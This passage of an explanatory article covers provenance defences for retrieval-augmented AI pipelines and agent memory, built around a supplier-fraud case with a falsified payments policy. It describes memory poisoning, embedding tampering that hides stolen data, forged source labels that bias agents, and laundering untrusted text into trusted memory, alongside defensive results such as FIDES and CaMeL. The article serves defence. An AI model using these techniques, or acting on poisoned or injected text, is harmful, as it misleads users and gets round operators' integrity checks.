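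C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, adds proof by using a chain of signed statements to tie an image, video or audio file to its capture device, its editing history and claims about who made it (Wanger, 2026, *VectorSmuggle*). Wanger suggests using the same approach for source documents. However, a signature on a whole file can't verify a 100-word chunk of text parsed from it, so a RAG pipeline's ingestion software would have to check the file's signature first and then create its own record for each chunk. An intranet page that employees edit in a browser may have no signed file to check.

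### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

A monitor checks a chunk by recomputing the hash of its text and comparing it with the hash stored in the record. But an intruder who can write to the index may be able to replace both the text and the stored hash.

A signature prevents this. The ingestion service uses a private key, which is a secret number, to calculate a signature for the record. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature fits the record, but not to create a signature for a different one. If the intruder changes the text and its hash, the old signature no longer fits. The intruder could still restore an old chunk with its valid signature, or delete a chunk and its record together.

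An append-only log can expose both if it uses a hash chain, as Shah and Kathrotia's does. For each new entry, the software calculates

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

where H is the hash function and hₙ₋₁ is the result for the previous entry. Suppose entry 1 records the genuine policy, entry 2 the false version and entry 3 the restored one. If the thief deletes entry 2, h₃ no longer matches, because the software calculated it from h₂. To guard against someone rewriting the whole log, the company can copy the latest hash to a separate system every hour, so that any change to entries before the last copy produces a mismatch.

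The table assumes that the thief doesn't have the signing key and that the monitor compares the index with the log.

| Manipulation | Hash | Signature | Append-only log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a chunk but not its record | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Someone replaces a chunk and its hash | Missed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Someone restores an old chunk with its old record | Missed | Missed | Exposed |
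| Someone deletes a chunk and its record | Missed | Missed | Exposed |
| Someone with permission edits the source page | Missed | Missed | Recorded as a normal edit |

In the supplier fraud (last row), the thief used the ordinary page editor, so the ingestion software would have correctly hashed, signed and logged the false policy.

### Signing the embeddings

A signature on the text alone doesn't protect its embedding. In the May 2026 study, Wanger found that an insider could hide stolen data in embeddings by altering them slightly, without visibly affecting search. Two standard anomaly detectors caught many of these alterations but did no better than chance on one kind, across five embedding models. Wanger also surveyed seven vector stores, the databases and libraries that hold embeddings, and found none with a built-in check on the embeddings' integrity or provenance, although an operator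 could add one. In Help Net Security's *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines*, Wanger says most companies have nobody monitoring this channel, but the study didn't survey companies.

Wanger's proposed defence, VectorPin, signs each embedding as soon as the model produces it. The signature covers a hash of the source text, the embedding model's name, a hash of the embedding's exact numbers, their format and length, and the time. Changing any of the numbers changes the hash, even if a detector would not flag the altered embedding. The checking software gives separate results for an altered embedding, a different source text, a different model and an unknown key, so the operator can respond to each differently. A signed record takes up an estimated 400 bytes, compared with 12,288 for an embedding of 3,072 numbers.

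The protection depends on which checks the operator runs. VectorPin always checks the signature, but it compares the embedding with the record only if the operator supplies the embedding, so a signature check alone would pass an altered embedding that still had its original record. Wanger recommends checking records before passages reach the model and re-verifying the whole index hourly or nightly. The signature also doesn't tie an embedding to a particular place in the index unless the operator adds an identifier, so someone could copy a valid chunk and its record into another collection.

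VectorPin would have passed the false payments policy. Wanger acknowledges that a document changed before embedding still passes the check.

### Ranking passages by source

If a pipeline records where each text came from, the retriever can favour trusted sources. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this on Aegis, the author's own memory software for AI agents. Aegis labels each memory by the channel it came through. The user's messages count as internal, while web pages and tool results count as untrusted. In simplified form, its ranking score is

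score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust

where trust is 0.7 for internal text and 0 for untrusted text, and the two weights determine how much each term counts.

Karunanidhi added 360 plainly worded false memories, about 1.2% of the total, to a standard memory test. Accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85% to 30%. A four-stage content filter that had caught 83% of indirect prompt injections blocked none of the false memories, which contained no instructions.

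Ranking by trust didn't help either at the software's default weights. An untrusted memory outranks an internal one if its advantage in similarity is greater than

0.7 × wₜ / wₛ

With weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, a false memory needs a similarity advantage of 0.175 to offset its lower trust score. The false memories reused the questions' wording, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so they still ranked highly, and accuracy was 32%. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 for trust and 0.45 for similarity, which raised the required advantage to 0.544, and tested three situations.

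| Untrusted text in the memory | Accuracy without trust ranking | Accuracy with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Only the false memories | 30% | 48% |
| The false memories and many harmless ones that don't contain the answers | 32% | 70% |
| The correct evidence, with no attack | 86% | 4% |

The 70% figure is inflated because the ranking also removed irrelevant text that had been competing with the evidence. In the last test, the ranking removed every piece of correct evidence for all 120 questions, and the assistant usually declined to answer instead of inventing an answer. An attacker who could change the label on a genuine source could therefore make the assistant ignore that source.

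Karunanidhi concludes that this kind of score has no suitable weight and proposes capping the number of untrusted passages instead, but hasn't built such a cap. In the tests, three of the 15 memories retrieved per question were false, so the cap would have to be lower than three to exclude any of them.

All of these rankings would favour the payments policy, because it came from an internal page. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) makes the effect explicit with the score

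trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

and drops any document that scores below 0.35. A document from a trusted source has a provenance value of 1, so it scores at least 0.45 and always stays, however many other passages contradict it. In the experiments, documents tagged as poisoned had a provenance value of 0.1. An operator wouldn't have that tag, because knowing which documents to tag is the original problem.

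### Do models use source labels sensibly?

An operator could also keep every passage and show the model where each one came from. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of contradictory tables about invented people, places and products, and measured how adding source labels changed the probability of each answer. Eleven of the models favored answers attributed to both government agencies and newspapers over those attributed to private individuals and social media users.

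That order seems reasonable, but repetition easily overturned it. When a government table contradicted one from a social media user, showing the user's table twice made all 13 models favour it, even though a second copy from the same person adds no evidence. The shift averaged about 30 percentage points. Telling the models to judge the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually didn't fully restore the original order. Training one small model further and giving it such a prompt reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. The models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so models that reason may behave differently.

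Models also respond differently to a source's stated track record. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed a wrong answer to a source that was supposedly right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The Gemma model followed it in 1.3%, 8.8% and 58.6% of cases, while GPT-5.4 followed it in 7.4%, 7.0% and 9.6%. The paper doesn't claim either pattern is correct, since some deference to a source that is right 90% of the time may be sensible.

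A clearer test uses a source that deserves no trust at all. If a source picks the right answer out of four with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong one at random, Bayes' rule shifts the log-odds of the answer it suggests by

log(3r / (1 − r))

At r = 25%, the source is only guessing and the shift is zero. Below that, its suggestion is evidence against the suggested answer. Yet Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* that two small models moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25% or zero. Warnings not to trust a quoted outside text weakened its effect but didn't remove it. These models have only about two billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

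A model can also identify the more reliable source and still make little use of that knowledge. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), the sources' track records changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only about 0.7 percentage points, even when the model had identified the more reliable source. Other models that were similarly good at identifying it responded much more strongly to the track records.

Labels can also make a false claim more influential. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models were especially likely to follow a false claim presented as the official result of a lookup tool. Retrieved passages often reach an AI agent as tool results, so the agent could be more likely to follow a poisoned one.

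In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in 12 agent models that choose items such as products or hotels. The models chose an item that met one fewer requirement than the alternative about two-thirds of the time when the worse item came from a source they preferred and the better one came from a source they disliked. Putting a preferred source's name on an item made the models choose it more often, so an attacker who could forge the label could bias a recommendation without changing the item's description. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models have similar preferences for a source's brand name and its web address when the two look alike. A lookalike address might therefore gain some of a brand's advantage, although this is an inference from the result.

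### Trust labels and tool calls

Software can enforce a label without relying on the model's judgement. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, checks labels before an agent uses a tool. One type of label lists everyone who could have written a piece of data. When the software combines two pieces, x and y, the result gets both lists:

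L(x, y) = L(x) ∪ L(y)

Suppose only the finance team can edit the supplier register, while finance and purchasing can both edit the payments policy. Anything the model produces after reading both gets the label {finance, purchasing}. The company could allow automatic payments only when the label is {finance}. An assistant that had read the false policy then couldn't make a payment, whatever instructions the policy contained.

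The same rule would also block a legitimate payment whenever the policy was in the context. FIDES reduces this problem by storing less trusted results as variables, which the main model can refer to by name without reading. In the supplier case, the assistant could pass the account number straight from the register to the payment tool. If the assistant needs information from untrusted text, a second model without tool access can read the text and return, for example, only "yes" or "no".

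Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, using GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded against FIDES with its rules switched on. But the rules made the agents less useful. With no attack under way, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four settings without the rules and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. FIDES did better with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, and Costa and colleagues expect further gains from stronger models.

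CaMeL, another 2025 system, follows a similar principle. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), one model writes the agent's plan as a program based on trusted input, and a separate model processes untrusted data but cannot change the plan. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and checks its rules before every tool call. The paper reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks.

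These systems control actions, but a false answer may not involve one. The zero for FIDES excludes attacks that altered text without triggering a forbidden action, because Costa and colleagues didn't count these as real injections. In the supplier case, the assistant only gave the employee an account number, and the company then made the payment. The rules Costa and colleagues tested wouldn't have stopped that answer. An operator could extend the check to answers and show a warning when an account number comes from a page that other departments can edit.

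### Finding every exposed answer

Once the supplier confirms that 9032 is wrong, the company has to correct every answer that used the false policy. Searching the logs for the false version's hash finds only the requests that retrieved it directly, not later ones that used a summary or a saved memory of it.

If each record lists the records it came from, software can start with the false version, find everything made directly from it, then everything made from those items, and continue until it finds nothing new. Suppose 12 requests retrieved the false policy, the assistant saved one of its answers as a memory, and three later requests used that memory. This search returns all 15 requests, while a search by hash finds only the 12 that retrieved the policy directly. Neither search can find an account number that an employee copied into an email outside the system.

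Provenance links have to exist before the investigation starts. *Compaction Laundering* (2026), a paper on how coding agents lose track of sources when they shorten their context, notes that the security organisation OWASP already advises developers to attach provenance to everything an agent writes to memory.

Not everyone on the list received a false answer. An employee who asked about spending limits might have retrieved the same policy without seeing the account number. The company can first contact people whose answers contain 9032, then check which of the remaining answers depended on the false text. Besides the removal tests for influence, it could use BLIP, a tool from *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026). BLIP searches for a minimal part of the input that can reproduce an equivalent answer. If two pages contain the same false number, either can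 be enough, so the first result may leave out the page under investigation. To address this, BLIP can return several distinct results.

### When the record is accurate and the text is false

When an authorised employee writes a falsehood, the record still passes every check. To keep the falsehood out, the company needs someone to check the claim itself, for instance by calling the supplier before approving a new account number. Even then, the approver can make an honest mistake. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting an agent's memory, acknowledges that such mistakes can still promote poisoned text.

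A compromised website presents a similar problem because its address is correct, and if the intruder controls the publishing system, the site may sign the false page as well. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) proposes that an agent act on untrusted information only after the user authorises that specific action or two independent trusted sources, such as an internal registry and a bank, confirm the information. Account 9032 would have failed the confirmation test because the supplier register still listed 4417. The test would be weaker if the company filled its register from the payments policy, since a false number could then appear in both. Louck's guarantee also depends on correct labels. If the system labelled a false page as trusted, the agent could act on it without confirmation.

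A summary that mixes trusted and untrusted text is harder to label. An agent might read an untrusted web page and save a note in its own words. If the software labels the note by its author, the web page's claim looks like the agent's own. Louck calls this laundering. Louck's proposed system, TMA-NM, gives each text the lowest trust level of anything that went into it, so rewriting a text can't raise its trust level. In Louck's tests with eight frontier models, laundering attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing types of defence and never against TMA-NM. *PerMIT* cautions that the versions of CaMeL and FIDES in those tests treated all retrieved memory as trusted, so the results don't show that every deployment of either system would fail.

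Testing only whether an attack succeeds immediately can miss laundering. In one test in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), the attack caused an unwanted action in 8.3% of cases, but the stored memory gained undeserved authority in 99%.

Giving a summary the lowest trust level of its sources is safe, but it can lead to useful text being excluded. If an assistant summarises nine internal pages and one outside email, the whole summary becomes untrusted. After many such summaries, much of the useful text in memory may carry that label, and a strict ranking would then exclude it, as it excluded the correct evidence in Karunanidhi's last test. Costa and colleagues point to a possible remedy from other researchers, though FIDES doesn't include it. In this method, software finds the inputs that influenced a response and generates the response again from those alone. If the email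 had no influence, the new summary could keep the internal label.

Old documents may have no provenance record. If the company signs a ten-year-old page today, the signature can show later changes but can't establish who wrote the page or whether someone altered it last year. Aegis labels unknown sources separately and gives them a trust value of 0.5. At the higher trust weight, a text from an unknown source has to be about 0.16 more similar to the question than an internal text to outrank it, compared with 0.54 for an untrusted text.

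Software can also estimate how trustworthy a document is from its relations to other documents. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that processing its largest collection, 1,037 documents, took about 0.3 hours on one graphics card. The resulting estimate can't replace a document's missing history. For a page that lists bank details, a finance clerk can do better by checking each account number with the supplier and recording the date.
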